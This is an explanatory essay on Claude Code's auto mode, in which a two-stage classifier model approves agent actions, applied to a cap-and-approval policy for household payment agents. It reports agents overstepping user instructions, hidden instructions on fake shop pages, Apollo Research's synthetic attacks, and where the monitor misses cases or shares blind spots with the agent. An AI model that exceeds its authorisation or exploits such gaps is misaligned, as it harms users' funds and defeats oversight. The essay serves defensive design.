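Claude Code's auto mode, now the default for many of Anthropic's customers, has another language model make most approval decisions. This is close to automatic screening by risk, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security* had identified as the only approach that promised both few interruptions and strong security. The paper had found no commercial system using it.

The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without review. Narrow rules that the user has written still apply, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any program. A classifier model decides whether to allow each remaining action. It receives only the user's messages and the exact actions the agent proposes, and checks whether the user authorised each action, not merely whether it would help with the task. By the same standard, "sort out Saturday's trip" would not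 authorise an agent to buy travel insurance.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first has flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, while the full process wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 percent, Anthropic reports. Usually the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

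A payment system could instead ask the payer whenever the first stage flags a payment. If the coding rates carried over, which is far from certain, a household with 40 good payments a month would get three or four requests, and the software would miss fewer bad payments. The payer would then have to judge the flagged payments well.

The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and an organisation can add its own prohibitions. A user who wants to take a prohibited action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. After an ordinary block, the agent is told the reason and instructed to look for a safer way without evading the decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is present.

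The return to manual approval brings in a person when something has clearly gone wrong and bad requests are more common than usual. But an attacker might welcome it, since people approve most dangerous requests. After the switch, a payment system should therefore still block any payment that it was set to refuse in all cases.

Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4 percent of flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3 percent of flagged manual-approval sessions, which suggests that automated review works at least as well in practice. But the comparison is not randomised, because users chose their own mode, and it covers only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Differences in flagging rates, which Anthropic doesn't publish, could also distort the comparison. If its safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, the same percentages would mean slightly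 more harmful sessions under auto mode overall. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to assign the mode at random and examine all the sessions or a random sample.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

A second model may not provide an independent check on the agent. If it has similar training, it may misinterpret an ambiguous instruction in the same way. If it reads the same fake shop website as the agent, the same hidden text may mislead it.

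Anthropic addresses this by restricting the classifier's input. The input leaves out the agent's explanations, which could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and web pages and files, where attackers hide their instructions. Anthropic tested a version that included this material, and it did worse at catching agents that overstepped. However, the restriction means that if the user didn't name an item, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a real list or made it up.

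This works well against persuasion and partly against hidden instructions, but it doesn't address blind spots that two similar models share. Human review isn't fully independent of the automated check either. In the tester study, people refused 15 percent of the dangerous commands that the check caught, but only 5 percent of those it missed. The second figure is imprecise because it rests on six refusals, but it suggests that some commands are hard for both people and the automated check to recognize as dangerous.

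Ordinary software fails in different ways from either. A 500-euro cap can't detect a fake hotel, but it blocks a 501-euro payment no matter what argument is made for it. Giving the reviewer facts from an independent source also helps. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. A payment reviewer could similarly get the payer's past payees and the shop's age from the bank instead of from the agent.

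### A policy for 40 payments a month

Suppose a household's agent proposes 40 payments in a typical month. The policy below combines most of these remedies. Its amounts are examples, and the bank or wallet, not the agent, enforces them.

| Payment | Number | Decision | Time to answer | Most it can cost in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill from a usual company, up to a fixed ceiling | 8 | Proceeds after a notice | 24 hours to object | €600 |
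| Order up to €50 from a shop on the household's list | 18 | Proceeds | None | €500 |
| Returnable order of €50 to €250 from a listed shop | 8 | Asks, in one basket a week | 48 hours, then lapses | Shared limit of €1,000 |
| Order up to €100 from a new shop | 2 | Asks separately | 24 hours, then lapses | Same shared limit |
| Tickets, travel and other non-returnable purchases up to €500 | 2 | Asks separately; the payer types the amount | Until the seller's deadline, at most 24 hours | Same shared limit |
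| Gift cards, transfers to individuals, any request above €500 or over a limit | 2 | Refused | None | €0 |

Of the 40 payments in this month, 26 proceed, 12 need approval and two are refused. The weekly baskets reduce the 12 approvals to eight requests. The median time for the most informative screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment was 33 seconds. At that rate, the payer would spend less than five minutes a month on the eight requests, compared with 22 minutes for reading all 40 payments.

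What happens when nobody answers depends on what paying or blocking would cost. The agent can pay bills without an answer because the household authorised them earlier and a missed premium may be expensive. Requests that need approval lapse if nobody answers, and the agent may ask once more if the purchase is still useful. The agent can have up to three requests open at once, plus a fourth if the seller has confirmed its deadline. After two refusals for the same purpose, the agent has to stop asking for a day.

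The card payment should start only after the payer has approved the request in the wallet. That request can wait 24 hours, but a 3DS challenge usually lasts about ten minutes, so the challenge should arrive while the payer still has the phone in hand. In Europe, the bank may also have to authenticate some of the 26 payments that would otherwise proceed, unless exemptions cover them. Approving an order from a new shop doesn't add the shop to the list, because one careless tap would then let the agent place small orders there indefinitely.

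If the payer approves every request without reading it, the most the household can lose in any 30 days is 600 + 500 + 1,000 = 2,100 euros. If the payer never answers and never objects to a bill, the most it can lose is 1,100 euros. If the only limit were 500 euros per payment, the same 40 payments could cost 20,000 euros. The real loss would usually be smaller than 2,100 euros, because some of that money would buy things the household wanted and it could return some orders.

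The 2,100-euro figure holds only if the totals cover a rolling 30 days and include every card and wallet the agent can use. Limits that reset on the first of the month would allow 4,200 euros to leave the account in two days. If each card or wallet were counted separately, each would have its own limit. A family that can't afford to lose 2,100 euros could cut the shared limit to 400 euros and the maximum loss to 1,500. It would then have to raise the limit in the bank's app before the agent could book a 450-euro holiday flight.
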